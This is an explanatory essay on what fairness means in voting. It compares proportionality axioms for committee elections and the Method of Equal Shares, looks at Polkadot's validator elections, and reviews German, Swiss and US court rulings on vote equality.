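"Spoiler" also needs a careful definition. In *Split Cycle* (2020), Holliday and Pacuit start with an obviously flawed one, in which b spoils the election for a if a would have won without b but b wins when b runs. That definition would count any newcomer who simply beats the favourite as a spoiler. An older axiom, *independence of clones*, covers only candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. Many people regarded Ralph Nader as a spoiler for Al Gore in the 2000 American presidential election, but some voters would surely have ranked George W. Bush between them, and the axiom does not apply if even one voter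 does so.

Even "dictator" has a technical meaning that can mislead. In Arrow's theorem, a dictator is anyone whose strict preferences always agree with society's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, has no opinions and adopts those of whoever is sitting closest. At least one other member always shares his preferences, so he is always in the majority and counts as a dictator, though he has no influence of his own.

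## Fairness as equal treatment, proportional shares or a floor for the worst-off

"Fair" is harder to define formally than "consistent" or "participation", because several criteria could reasonably be called fair and they favour different outcomes. Suppose 100 voters, in groups of 60, 30 and 10, elect a council of ten. Everyone in a group approves the same ten candidates, and no candidate is approved by more than one group. The notation 6/3/1 describes a council with six candidates approved by the largest group, three by the middle group and one by the smallest.

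### Three fair councils

If fairness means that every approval counts the same, the ten candidates with the most approvals should win. Each of the largest group's candidates has 60 approvals, so that group wins all ten seats. If fairness means that each group gets seats in proportion to its share of the voters, the three groups get six, three and one seats.

Fairness can also mean looking after the worst-off voters first. A rule based on this idea gives as many voters as possible at least one winner they approve, then as many as possible at least two, and so on. *Beyond Lower Quota* (Baychkov, Lackner and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the voting analogue of *leximin*, a principle from welfare economics that compares outcomes by how the worst-off person does, then the next worst-off, and so on. Nine seats are enough to give every voter three winners they approve. The tenth goes to the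 largest group, where it helps the most people, so the council is 4/3/3.

| What fairness means | Council | Approved winners, added up over all voters | Fewest approved winners for any voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every approval counts the same | 10/0/0 | 600 | 0 |
| Seats in proportion to voters | 6/3/1 | 460 | 1 |
| The worst-off come first | 4/3/3 | 360 | 3 |

All three rules are anonymous, since the result depends only on how many voters cast each ballot. A charter that promises "equal treatment of all voters" therefore gives no reason to choose one over another. A club that has only ever elected a chair could easily miss the choice, because all three rules would elect a candidate of the largest group when there is only one seat to fill.

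In *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, a textbook on electing committees with approval ballots, Lackner and Skowron (2020) suggest matching the idea of fairness to the committee's purpose. Counting approvals makes sense for a prize shortlist, where the aim may simply be to pick the strongest candidates. A body that represents its voters should be proportional. A group that meets to deliberate should contain as many different opinions as possible, without extra weight for the popular ones, which favours something like the worst-off-first rule.

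Group size has very little effect under that rule. If the groups had 98, 1 and 1 members, the council would still be 4/3/3. The rule is also easy to exploit. Suppose the ten voters in the smallest group agree to each approve a different one of their ten candidates. The rule would then elect one candidate from each of the larger groups and eight from the smallest, because that leaves the fewest voters with no candidate they approved. A tenth of the voters would win eight of the ten seats. This matters less for a panel that only airs opinions than for a council that makes decisions.

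### Justified representation

Proportionality is easy to recognise when the ballots fall into separate blocks. When ballots overlap, a definition has to specify which groups of voters have a claim and what they can claim. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, started from the idea that if n voters fill k seats, every n/k voters deserve one seat. In the example, n/k is 10.

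Their basic axiom, *justified representation* (JR), requires that in any group of at least n/k voters who all approve a common candidate, at least one member approves at least one winner. The council 10/0/0 violates JR twice, because no one in the group of 30 voters or the group of 10 approves any winner.

The council 8/1/1 satisfies JR, although the group of 30 voters has only one seat. So does 1/1/8, where the smallest group has eight seats. Of the 66 ways to divide ten seats among the three groups, 36 satisfy JR. Lackner and Skowron conclude that JR cannot count as a proportionality axiom, since it guarantees even a very large group only one representative. That seems right, because an organisation that wanted "proportional representation" and adopted JR would have ruled out little more than the worst cases of exclusion.

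*Extended justified representation* (EJR) entitles larger groups to more winners. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, if a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve at least ℓ candidates in common, at least one member must approve at least ℓ winners. The 30 voters are three times n/k and agree on ten candidates, so at least one of them must approve at least three winners. Under 8/1/1 each of them approves only one, so that council fails EJR. The three groups are entitled to six, three and one winners, which add up to ten, so 6/3/1 is the only division that satisfies EJR.

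It may seem odd that EJR asks for only one satisfied member. Aziz and colleagues show why it can't ask for all of them. Nine voters fill three seats, so every three voters who agree on a candidate have a claim:

| Voters | 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | a | a, b | b | b, c | c | c, d | d |

Each of the four candidates has exactly three supporters, at least one of whom approves nobody else. Giving every supporter a winner they approve would therefore require electing all four candidates, but there are only three seats.

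The guarantee also applies to subgroups, which makes it stronger than it looks. If a group can claim ℓ winners, some member must approve at least ℓ winners. Without that member, the group is still large enough to claim ℓ − 1, so another member must approve at least ℓ − 1, and so on. Lackner and Skowron report that the group's members must therefore approve at least (ℓ − 1)/2 winners on average.

A third version sits between the two. Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues (2016), in *Proportional Justified Representation*, thought that the focus on a single member did not match what people mean by a well-represented group. Their axiom, *proportional justified representation* (PJR), applies to the same groups as EJR but requires only that the members between them approve at least ℓ winners. In their example, eight voters fill four seats:

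| Voters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₁, c₅, c₆ | c₂, c₅, c₆ | c₃, c₅, c₆ | c₄, c₅, c₆ |

The committee c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ gives every voter a representative, and each winner represents exactly two voters. It satisfies PJR but not EJR. Voters 5 to 8 are half the electorate and agree on two candidates, so EJR requires at least one of them to approve two winners, but each approves only one. Any committee that satisfies EJR has to include c₅ or c₆, which leaves at least one of the first four voters without a representative. An organisation that mainly wants everyone to have a representative therefore has a reason to prefer PJR, the weaker axiom, although it guarantees large groups much lower average satisfaction.

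These axioms also differ in how easily an auditor can check a result. To check JR, the auditor counts, for each losing candidate, the supporters who approved none of the winners; the committee fails if any count reaches n/k. Aziz and colleagues proved that checking EJR is computationally hard in general, although it is trivial when the ballots form three blocks.

### Groups that could do better on their own

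JR, PJR and EJR protect only voters who agree on some of the same candidates. The *core*, a stability condition from game theory, drops this requirement. A group of voters can object to the elected committee by proposing a set of candidates T if the group has at least n/k voters per candidate in T and every member approves more candidates in T than in the committee. A committee is in the core if no group can object in this way.

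Aziz and colleagues give an example with 20 voters and ten seats. Three voters approve x₁ and y, three approve x₁ and z, and the other 14 approve x₂ to x₁₀. Electing x₁ to x₁₀ satisfies EJR, because the first six voters agree only on x₁. But six voters are enough for three seats, and if they proposed x₁, y and z, each of them would have two approved winners instead of one, so the committee is not in the core. Their objection is reasonable, and EJR permits the committee only because the six disagree about their second candidate.

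In the running example, the council 6/3/1 is in the core. The council 8/1/1 is not, because the 30 voters could propose three of their own candidates. The council 4/3/3 is not in the core either, because the 60 voters could propose six of theirs.

For years nobody knew whether every election with approval ballots has a committee in the core, so it was risky to promise one. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that one always exists, and gave an efficient method for finding it. Checking whether a given committee is in the core remains hard in general, but they also define a stronger condition that is quick to check.

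Rankings need a different definition, because they do not show which candidates a voter accepts. The standard axiom for rankings is *proportionality for solid coalitions*, which goes back to Henry Droop in 1881 and the philosopher Michael Dummett in 1984. Voters form a *solid coalition* for a set of candidates if they all rank every candidate in the set above every candidate outside it, even if they order the candidates within the set differently. A solid coalition of at least ℓ × n/k voters must get at least ℓ winners from the set, or the whole set if it has fewer than ℓ candidates. If the voters in the running example ranked their own ten candidates on top, the axiom would again require 6/3/1.

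"Solid" is a demanding condition. Suppose the 30 voters still rank their own ten candidates very highly, but each puts one of the largest group's ten candidates first, with three voters choosing each of them. The 30 no longer rank their own ten above everyone else, so the axiom doesn't guarantee their own candidates any seats. Small changes in rankings can also stop the independence of clones axiom from applying.

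### The Method of Equal Shares

A criterion is of little use without a practical method for finding a committee that satisfies it. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) introduced one such method under the provisional name Rule X. It is now called the *Method of Equal Shares*, and several cities have used it to decide on public spending.

Every voter gets one euro of imaginary money, and electing a candidate costs n/k euros, here 10. In each round, the rule calculates, for each remaining candidate, the smallest amount q that lets the candidate's supporters cover the cost if each pays q, or all their remaining money if they have less than q. It elects the candidate with the smallest q and collects the payments. It stops when no remaining candidate's supporters have enough money together to cover the cost.

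In the first round, electing one of their candidates would cost each of the 60 voters about 17 cents, each of the 30 about 33 cents and each of the 10 one euro. The largest group's candidate wins because that candidate costs each supporter the least.

| Rounds | Supporters of the winner | Each pays, per round | The group's money after these rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 60 | €0.17 | €60 − 6 × €10 = €0 |
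| 7 to 9 | 30 | €0.33 | €30 − 3 × €10 = €0 |
| 10 | 10 | €1.00 | €10 − €10 = €0 |

The result is 6/3/1. The largest group wins the first six rounds, just as it would if the rule counted approvals, but then it has no money left to stop the other groups from electing their candidates.

The method also satisfies EJR on overlapping ballots. Suppose a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters agrees on ℓ candidates, at least one of whom has not yet won. As long as every member has at least 1/ℓ euros left, the group can afford that candidate at 1/ℓ each. The rule always picks the cheapest option, so while this holds, no member pays more than 1/ℓ for any winner. The first member whose money falls below 1/ℓ has therefore paid for at least ℓ winners, which is what EJR requires.

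Buying seats this way can leave some of them empty. Lackner and Skowron give an example with ten seats and five separate groups of 60, 20, 10, 8 and 2 voters. The three largest groups spend all their money on six, two and one candidates. The group of 8 has only 8 euros, too little to buy a candidate, so the tenth seat stays empty. If the organisers give it to the remaining candidate with the most approvals, the largest group gets a seventh seat. If they fill it so that as many voters as possible have a representative, it goes to the group of 8. EJR allows both, so this technical choice decides which group gets the seat, and it belongs in the written rules before the vote.

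*Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (Baychkov, 2026) points out that the payments help explain the outcome to voters. A losing group can see that it had 8 euros and needed 10. The method's main drawback is a lower total number of approvals, which falls from 600 to 460 in the running example. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (Baychkov, Brill and Peters, 2025) studied how large this loss can become when projects have different costs, and found that no rule with comparable proportionality guarantees can ensure a substantially better total.

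### Equal influence or equal satisfaction

People who favor proportionality may still disagree about what it requires. Peters and Skowron show this with an example in which six voters fill 12 seats. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all approve the same three candidates, and each also approves one candidate whom nobody else approves. Voters 4, 5 and 6 each approve three candidates of their own.

| | Seats for candidates of voters 1–3 | Seats for candidates of voters 4–6 | Approved winners for each of voters 1–3 | Approved winners for each of voters 4–6 |
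|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Equal Shares | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Proportional Approval Voting | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Equal Shares gives each half of the electorate half the seats. The first three voters each get more winners because they can share the cost of the candidates they agree on. Proportional Approval Voting, which gives less weight to each further winner a voter approves, makes all six voters equally satisfied but leaves the first three with a quarter of the seats. Peters and Skowron describe the Equal Shares outcome as a fair distribution of power and the Proportional Approval Voting outcome as a fair distribution of welfare. They proved that the two can't be fully reconciled, because no rule that chooses committees solely by how many winners each voter approves can guarantee equal power in their sense.

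Which is fairer depends on what the seats are for. If the 12 winners are films for a long flight, satisfaction matters, and it would be strange for some passengers to get twice as many films they like as others. If the winners are members of a parliament who will vote on laws, half of the voters could reasonably object to holding only a quarter of the seats.

The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén made a related complaint about Proportional Approval Voting in 1899. In Peters and Skowron's adaptation of his example, there are five seats to fill. Candidate a and four candidates of party B are approved by 3,000 voters, while a and four candidates of party C are approved by another 1,000. Proportional Approval Voting elects a and all four B candidates, with a score of 7,850, against 7,750 if one C candidate replaces a B. The shared candidate counts as the smaller party's whole share, so that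 party gets no seat of its own. Under Equal Shares, all 4,000 voters split the cost of a, and their remaining budgets buy three seats for B and one for C. Phragmén thought that a voting method must not discourage parties from agreeing on candidates, and the argument for equal power is strong on this point.

### How Polkadot translated decentralisation and security

Polkadot is a blockchain network, in which many computers maintain a shared record of transactions without a central authority. The computers that check new entries are called *validators*. Token holders put up some of their tokens as collateral, called their *stake*, and submit approval ballots for the validators they trust. Every few hours, an election fills several hundred validator seats, with each ballot weighted by stake. The designers wanted the network to be decentralised and secure. Cevallos and Stewart (2021) describe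 how they turned both aims into formal criteria in *A Verifiably Secure and Proportional Committee Election Rule*.

Cevallos and Stewart had a warning in EOS, another network, which elected its 21 validators by simply counting approvals. Users complained of centralisation. They quote an earlier finding that, at one point, controlling delegates who represented 2.2 percent of stakeholders would have been enough to halt the system.

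They reasoned that a network stays decentralised if every faction of its token holders is represented among the validators. No faction should therefore have fewer seats than its stake deserves, a requirement they formalised as PJR. JR would have been too weak because it entitles a large holder to only one seat, which gives the holder a reason to split the stake among several false identities and claim a seat for each. Under PJR, the number of seats a holder is entitled to grows with the stake, so splitting it gains nothing.

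For security, the network has to prevent the opposite danger, *overrepresentation*, where a group holds more seats than its stake should buy. An attacker can create any number of voters and candidates but has a limited amount of stake. Some attacks require a third or a half of the seats, and others perhaps 5 percent. Cevallos and Stewart did not want to fix one threshold, so they looked for the committee whose lowest cost per seat, across all sets of winners, is as high as possible. The cost per seat of a set is the total stake of the voters who approve at least one winner in it, divided by the number of winners in it.

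They proved that this number is the same as *maximin support*, which Sánchez-Fernández, Fernández García and colleagues (2016), in *The Maximin Support Method*, had introduced for other reasons. To calculate it, each voter's vote is a quantity to divide among the winners whom that voter approves. The division should make the support of the least supported winner as large as possible, and that winner's support is the committee's score. In the running example, everyone has one vote and each group can only support its own winners:

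| Council | Votes per seat in the groups of 60, 30 and 10 | Maximin support |
|---|---|---|
| 10/0/0 | 60/10 = 6; none; none | 6 |
| 8/1/1 | 60/8 = 7.5; 30; 10 | 7.5 |
| 6/3/1 | 10; 10; 10 | 10 |
| 4/3/3 | 15; 10; 10/3 ≈ 3.3 | 3.3 |

No council can score more than 10, because 100 votes fill ten seats, so 6/3/1 has the best possible score. The fairest council by the worst-off-first standard is the least secure of the four, because an attacker who controlled the ten voters in the smallest group would hold three seats, or one for about every 3.3 votes.

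A voting rule can guarantee groups against underrepresentation and still let an attacker win more than a proportional share of seats. Cevallos and Stewart describe an election in which the first honest voter approves only c₁, the second approves c₁ and c₂, and so on. One more voter, the attacker, approves only their own candidates. With 100 seats and 100 honest voters, Proportional Approval Voting gives the attacker nine seats for less than 1 percent of the votes. The attacker's ninth winner adds 1/9 to the total score. The honest candidate next in line for that seat, c₉₂, has nine supporters, but each already has 91 approved winners, so electing c₉₂ would add slightly less, 9/92. The Method of Equal Shares also gives the attacker more seats as the committee grows, though the number rises more slowly. A rule that maximises maximin support never gives this attacker more than one seat.

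EJR can even conflict with security. In the election with eight voters and four seats, the committee c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ gives every winner the support of two votes. Any other committee leaves some voter without a winner, so at most seven votes are shared among the four winners, and the least-supported winner has at most 1.75. The most secure committee is therefore the one that violates EJR, but it satisfies PJR. This was the designers' other reason for choosing PJR. They developed a rule that always satisfies PJR and achieves a maximin support of at least the best possible score divided by 3.15. Anyone can check that a given result meets these guarantees much faster than they could compute the result.

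The translation is careful, and most of its assumptions are easy to see. One is that two tokens should count twice as much as one, so the rule treats tokens equally rather than people. That suits a system in which attackers risk losing their stake, but it would be a strange idea of fairness almost anywhere else. Another is that decentralisation depends on which token holders are represented on the committee. If every faction approved validators who rent machines in the same data centre, a single power cut could take the whole committee offline even though it satisfied PJR.

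"Overrepresentation" has a second formal meaning, which Baychkov and colleagues base on a group's *upper quota*, its exact share of the seats rounded up. In the election with groups of 60, 20, 10, 8 and 2, the largest group's upper quota is six. Yet maximin support favours giving it a seventh seat, because each of its seats would still have about 8.6 votes behind it, while a seat for the group of 8 would have only 8. This is the right answer if the concern is how much it costs to buy a seat, but a constitution that said no party may have more than its share would have to use the upper quota instead.

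### Groups that the ballots do not show

In all of these axioms, a group is a set of voters whose ballots have something in common, regardless of need, history or demography. Suppose ten of the 100 voters live on a flood plain, six in the largest group, three in the middle one and one in the smallest. They are as numerous as the smallest group but approved no candidates in common, so they have no claim as flood-plain residents under any of these criteria. New Zealand's Royal Commission wanted the House to reflect gender, ethnicity and class, but a rule can satisfy EJR without achieving any of that.

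Voters who do think of themselves as a group can also lose their claim by spreading their approvals. If each of the 30 voters approved only one of the group's ten candidates, three voters for each, no candidate would have the ten supporters needed for a seat, so neither EJR nor the core would guarantee the group anything.

Baychkov and colleagues simulated a less extreme version. Two groups of 50 voters together elect ten candidates, and every voter approves the ten candidates closest to their own position. Only ten candidates are close to the first group, so its ballots are identical, while 90 are close to the second group, whose ballots vary. Over 1,000 simulated elections, Proportional Approval Voting gave the second group 3.5 seats on average. The Method of Equal Shares gave it between 1.7 and 3.4, depending on how the method filled the seats it had initially left empty. The second group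 made up half of the voters but got about a third of the seats or less, mainly because it had more candidates to choose from.

Defenders of the axioms can reply that the second group is really many small groups, each too small to deserve a seat. Baychkov and colleagues acknowledge that it could be seen this way because its members' preferences are so diverse. The axioms also let voters decide what they have in common, so nobody has to draw up an official list of groups that count, which would be contentious and soon out of date. A minority that cares about its shared identity can approve the same candidates, as the flood-plain residents could if flooding mattered more to them than whatever divides them.

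This is a good reply when voters have suitable candidates and can coordinate. It is weaker when nobody from the minority is standing, and coordinating is harder for people with less time or fewer contacts. An organisation that owes a particular group representation, for example because of past exclusion, should probably write that into the model as a constraint on the permitted outcomes and apply proportionality to the rest. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) extends the Method of Equal Shares to elections with such constraints, so the two approaches are compatible.

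The axioms also don't account for how much voters care. A voter who would be content with any of ten candidates may hand in the same ballot as one who desperately wants a particular candidate. Lackner and Skowron note that voters also can't express that two candidates would work well together or should never serve together. In the council example, three winners therefore count as three times as good as one for every member of the group of 30, even if all 30 care about only one of the three.

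One response is to collect more information by using *additive utilities*, where each voter gives every candidate a number and a committee's value to that voter is the sum of its members' numbers. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) extends EJR-style guarantees to these ballots and proves that the Method of Equal Shares satisfies a strong version of them. Voters who give a candidate a higher number pay more towards electing that candidate, but their budgets are no larger. How strongly a group's members feel therefore affects what the group gets for its share, but the size of that share depends only on the number of voters.

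Many defenders of proportional shares would refuse on principle to give a larger share to people who feel strongly. Doing so would give everyone a reason to exaggerate, and it is not clear how anyone could compare the strength of two people's feelings. But these objections support equal shares only as a way to divide influence. If the ten seats were ten grants and the smallest group needed the money to keep its members housed, its being a tenth of the voters would be a poor reason to give it only one grant.

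## How courts have turned equal voting rights into numerical tests

An organisation can choose the meaning of fairness that suits its purpose, but a court judging an election has to start from a constitution, and constitutions are usually brief on the subject. Germany's constitution requires "equal" elections, Switzerland's guarantees political rights, and the US constitution distributes seats in the House of Representatives among the states "according to their respective Numbers". Judges in all three countries have had to work out what these words imply for how seats are calculated.

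### Germany: votes that cost a party a seat

Article 38 of the German constitution requires general, direct, free, equal and secret elections to the Bundestag, the national parliament. Each voter has a "first vote" for a candidate in the local constituency and a "second vote" for a party's list of candidates in the voter's state. The second vote largely determines how many seats each party gets.

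In 2005, German electoral law distributed the Bundestag's 598 regular seats among the parties according to their national second-vote totals, and then divided each party's seats among its lists in the 16 states. In each state, a party's constituency winners took its seats first, and candidates from its list filled the rest. If a party won more constituencies in a state than the number of seats allotted to its list there, it kept the extra seats as *overhang seats*, and the Bundestag grew.

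These rules could produce *negative vote weight*, where additional votes for a party reduce its number of seats. Lübbert (2009) explained the mechanism in *Negative Stimmgewichte und die Reform des Bundestags-Wahlrechts*, a briefing for the Bundestag. Suppose a party loses enough second votes in one state to move one of its seats to its list in another state, but too few to change the number of seats it is due nationally. If the party has won more constituencies in the first state than the number of seats its list is due there, it keeps all its members in that state, and one more of them counts as an overhang seat. It also gains a member in the other state, so losing votes gives it an extra seat overall.

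Voters can't usually exploit this, because the whole country votes on the same day. In 2005, however, a candidate in a Dresden constituency died eleven days before the election, so voting there took place two weeks later than elsewhere. With every other result published, anyone could calculate how many second votes the CDU, the main centre-right party, could receive there before more would hurt it. Haug (2012), in *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht als Gesetzgeber anstelle des Gesetzgebers*, put the limit at 41,226. Above it, the CDU's third seat in Saarland would move to Saxony, Dresden's state, and raise the number due to the party's list there from 10 to 11. But the CDU had already won 13 constituencies in Saxony, so the eleventh seat would not give it an additional member there.

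The CDU had received 49,638 second votes in the constituency in 2002, far more than it now wanted. According to Der Spiegel's *Der Charme des Partykillers* (2008), its supporters were urged to give their second votes to other parties. The party won the constituency with first votes, received only 38,208 second votes, and kept its seat in Saarland.

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that negative vote weight violated both the equality and the directness of elections. According to the court's summary, *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act* (2008), a vote must be able to help the party it is for, and voters must be able to tell whether it will. A vote may still have no effect, as happens to votes for losing candidates under a majority system. The problem also arose outside Dresden. In Hamburg, the SPD, the main centre-left party, could have claimed one more seat with about 19,500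 fewer second votes. The court let the election stand and gave parliament until 30 June 2011 to change the law.

The court's test resembles monotonicity, with parties and seats in place of candidates and victory, because the CDU could gain when a supporter switched to another party. It also resembles participation, because the CDU could gain when a supporter stayed at home. However, the test is looser than an axiom because the court was prepared to overlook negative vote weight in rare and unavoidable cases. The court did not need to define "rare" in 2008 because, as Haug notes, the effect had occurred at every Bundestag election since 1980.

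### Fifteen years of repairs

Parliament missed the deadline by three months. Its 2011 law reversed the order of the calculation, dividing the 598 seats first among the states, according to how many people had voted in each, and then among the parties. A party's seats could no longer move between its state lists, but each state's share of the seats now depended on turnout. If some of a party's supporters stayed at home, their state could lose a seat to another state. The party might keep all its seats in the first state and gain the extra seat in the second.

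Campaigners applied the new law to the Dresden vote in *Beispiele für negatives Stimmgewicht nach dem neuen Wahlgesetz* (2011). If 5,000 CDU voters had stayed at home, Saxony would have received 33 seats instead of 34, and the CDU's list would have been due 10 instead of 11. The party would still have kept the constituency, so it would not actually have lost a seat in Saxony. Switching to another party would no longer have had this effect, because it leaves turnout unchanged. The reform had therefore fixed the failure that resembles a monotonicity violation, but not the one that resembles a participation violation.

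The court struck down the law in July 2012, considering negative vote weight at least about as likely as before. Haug disputes this estimate, arguing that the freed seat also has to go to a state where the same party has the best claim to it, which would happen only about one time in five in a five-party system. The calculation is rough, but Haug is right that the court gave examples of the effect and little reason to think it was still as common. Because the test tolerated rare cases, the verdict depended on a frequency that nobody had properly measured.

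The judges also limited overhang seats, of which there had been 24 in 2009. A party with overhang seats needs fewer second votes per seat than its rivals, so its voters have more influence. The court accepted some inequality of this kind as the price of local representatives, but only up to about half the size of the smallest permitted parliamentary group. The Bundestag's *Negatives Stimmgewicht* gives the calculation. A group needs 5 percent of the members, so the limit is

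598 × 0.05 ÷ 2 = 14.95, or about 15 seats.

A 2013 law allotted seats to the states by population instead of turnout, according to a later judgment (Omnilex, 2023). Because of the 2012 ruling, it also gave the other parties extra seats to balance any overhang (*Joint Opinion on the Amendments to the Federal Election Act*). This restored proportionality between the parties but made the Bundestag much larger. The Library of Congress (2024) counted 733 members, although the law in force at the 2021 election provided for 598. In 2020, Parliament tried to slow the growth by leaving up to three overhang seats unbalanced, which the Federal Constitutional Court accepted (*The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional*).

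The 2023 reform fixed the number of seats at 630 and abolished overhang seats for parties. A party's candidate who wins the most first votes in a constituency now takes a seat only if the party's second votes cover it. When a party has more constituency winners in a state than seats, the winners with the lowest percentages of first votes get no seat. No party can hold more seats than its second votes entitle it to, so the mechanism that operated in Dresden no longer exists.

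The Federal Constitutional Court's *The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law* (2024) reports that the court upheld this part of the reform unanimously. The drawback is that a candidate can win a constituency and not enter parliament. The *Joint Opinion* calls constituencies without a seat a side effect of proportional distribution, and treats the greater weight of the second vote as a political choice. Someone who shared the Jenkins Commission's concern for the link between MPs and constituencies might consider such constituencies a serious loss.

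The 2024 judgment also faulted, by seven votes to one, the rule that a party with less than 5 percent of second votes gets no seats. The judges accepted the figure itself, but the rule could have excluded the CSU, which stands only in Bavaria. Because the CSU always forms a joint group with the CDU, excluding it would not serve the rule's purpose of stopping parliament from splintering into small groups. Until parliament changed the law, parties below 5 percent would still get seats if their candidates won at least three constituencies.

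### Switzerland: how many votes make a seat certain

Swiss courts had a different problem, because many votes in small districts had no effect. Article 34 of the Swiss constitution guarantees political rights but does not mention proportionality. The Federal Supreme Court derived from it a requirement that all votes should contribute equally to the distribution of seats when a parliament is elected proportionally.

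To test this, the court uses the *natural quorum*, the share of the vote that guarantees a party a seat in a district. Under the method that the city of Zurich then used, the natural quorum in a district with M seats is 1/(M + 1) (Pukelsheim and Schuhmacher 2011). There are enough seats for every party above that share, because M + 1 such parties would together have more than all the votes. Zurich's smallest district had two seats, so its natural quorum was a third. After the 2002 city election, the court ruled that Zurich's division into districts was unconstitutional.

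The court set 10 percent as the highest generally acceptable natural quorum. A district with n seats has a natural quorum of 1/(n + 1), so it needs at least nine seats to meet this limit. Zurich could have merged its small districts, but it kept them and adopted *biproportional apportionment*, which it first used on 12 February 2006. This method distributes seats proportionally among the parties across the whole city while giving each district its fixed number of seats. *Apportionment with Parity Constraints* (2021) credits the method's formal definition to Balinski and Demange. The Swiss version is named after the mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim.

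Suppose two districts have 100 voters and two seats each:

| District | Votes for A | Votes for B | Seats if each district is separate | Seats under biproportional apportionment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 68 | 32 | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |
| South | 74 | 26 | A 2, B 0 | A 2, B 0 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | A 4, B 0 | A 3, B 1 |

Party B has less than a third of the votes in each district. Under Zurich's old method it wins no seats, although it has 29 percent of all votes.

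Biproportional apportionment starts with each party's total votes. There are 200 votes for four seats, or 50 per seat, so A is due 142/50 = 2.84 seats and B is due 58/50 = 1.16. These round to three and one. The method must then place those seats so that each district still has two. Dividing each party's votes in each district by 50 gives A 1.36 seats in North and 1.48 in South, and B 0.64 and 0.52. Rounding these would give each party one seat in each district, so B would have two seats instead of one.

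The method therefore adjusts the divisor for each party's votes and, where necessary, each district's, until all the totals are correct. Here, dividing A's votes by 47.5 and B's by 60 is enough. A then has 1.43 in North and 1.56 in South, which round to one and two seats. B has 0.53 and 0.43, which round to one and zero, so its only seat is in North, where it is stronger.

This can produce odd results within a district. If each district had one seat and A won them by 60 to 40 and 55 to 45, each party would be due one seat overall, so B would get the seat in the second district although it lost there. Germany's constituency winners who are denied seats have the same complaint. In both countries, the cause is a fixed number of seats combined with proportionality across a wider area. The problem is less severe in districts with several seats, since the largest party there will usually win at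 least one.

The court has applied its test beyond Zurich. Omnilex's *Uri Landrats election system violates political rights* summarises a case in which the court held that a canton that commits itself to proportional elections must achieve equality across the whole canton, not just within each district. The court had allowed exceptions to the 10 percent limit for cantons with long-established districts. But in a case about Valais, summarised in Omnilex's *Valais district based proportional voting violates federal voting rights*, it took into account that cantons can keep small districts and still be fairly proportional by grouping districts together or using Pukelsheim's method. These alternatives made the exceptions harder to justify.

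However, a low natural quorum does not guarantee equality across a canton. In a canton with ten districts of nine seats each, every district meets the 10 percent limit. But a party with 9 percent of the votes in every district could win none of the 90 seats, although its proportional share would be about eight. The quorum is easy to check before an election because it depends only on the number of seats, but this also means it can't show how votes will turn into seats.

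Biproportional apportionment comes closer to the court's principle, but it balances only parties and districts. An organisation might also want the seats to reflect another characteristic of the candidates. According to *Proportionality in Multiple Dimensions to Design Electoral Systems* (2024), an exact solution does not always exist with more than two dimensions, but an approximate solution does if small deviations are acceptable.

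### The United States: two ways to measure the same gap

The American case was a dispute over which formula to use, with no paradox or excluded party. Montana lost one of its two seats in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census and argued that a different formula would have produced more equal districts. In its opinion in *Montana v. Department of Commerce* (1992), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court accepted Montana's arithmetic but rejected its conclusion.

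The House had 435 seats for 249,022,783 people, so the ideal district had 572,466. Every state must have at least one seat, and no district may cross a state border. Since 1941, the law had required the *method of equal proportions*, or Hill method. Montana preferred the *method of the harmonic mean*, or Dean method. The only change would have been to move one seat from Washington to Montana.

| | Hill: Montana 1 seat, Washington 9 | Dean: Montana 2 seats, Washington 8 |
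|---|---|---|
| People per district, Montana | 803,655 | 401,828 |
| People per district, Washington | 543,105 | 610,993 |
| Absolute difference from the ideal, Montana | 231,189 | 170,638 |
| Absolute difference from the ideal, Washington | 29,361 | 38,527 |
| Sum of the absolute differences | 260,550 | **209,165** |
| Relative difference from the ideal, Montana | **40.4%** | 42.5% |
| Relative difference from the ideal, Washington | **5.4%** | 6.7% |

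The relative difference between a district's population and the ideal is the larger number minus the smaller, divided by the smaller. With one seat, Montana's relative difference is 231,189/572,466, or 40.4 percent. With two seats, each district's population would be below the ideal, so the relative difference is 170,638/401,828, or 42.5 percent. A second seat would therefore reduce the difference in number of people but increase the relative difference.

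Absolute differences can favour different allocations depending on whether one counts people per representative or representatives per person. Under the Hill method, Montana had 1.24 representatives per million people and Washington 1.84, a gap of 0.60. Under the Dean method, the figures would have been 2.49 and 1.64, a gap of 0.85, so by this absolute measure Montana should have had one seat. Relative differences favour the same allocation either way, and partly for this reason a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had recommended the Hill method. The committee also found that the Hill method was in the middle of five workable methods in how much it favoured small states.

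A lower court had agreed with Montana, relying on an earlier decision that districts within a state must be as equal as possible. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Within a state, reducing the absolute differences between districts also reduces the relative differences, so judges do not have to choose between the two measures. Between states, the measures could conflict, and the justices found that "neither mathematical analysis nor constitutional interpretation provides a conclusive answer". They left the choice to Congress, which had made it in apparent good faith and had kept the same method for half a century.

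Montana therefore got no second seat, and the constitution still had no official measure of equality between states. In a separate case, Massachusetts argued that the same constitutional promise required another formula, the *method of major fractions*, which minimises absolute differences in representatives per person. That formula would not have given Montana a second seat either.

### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

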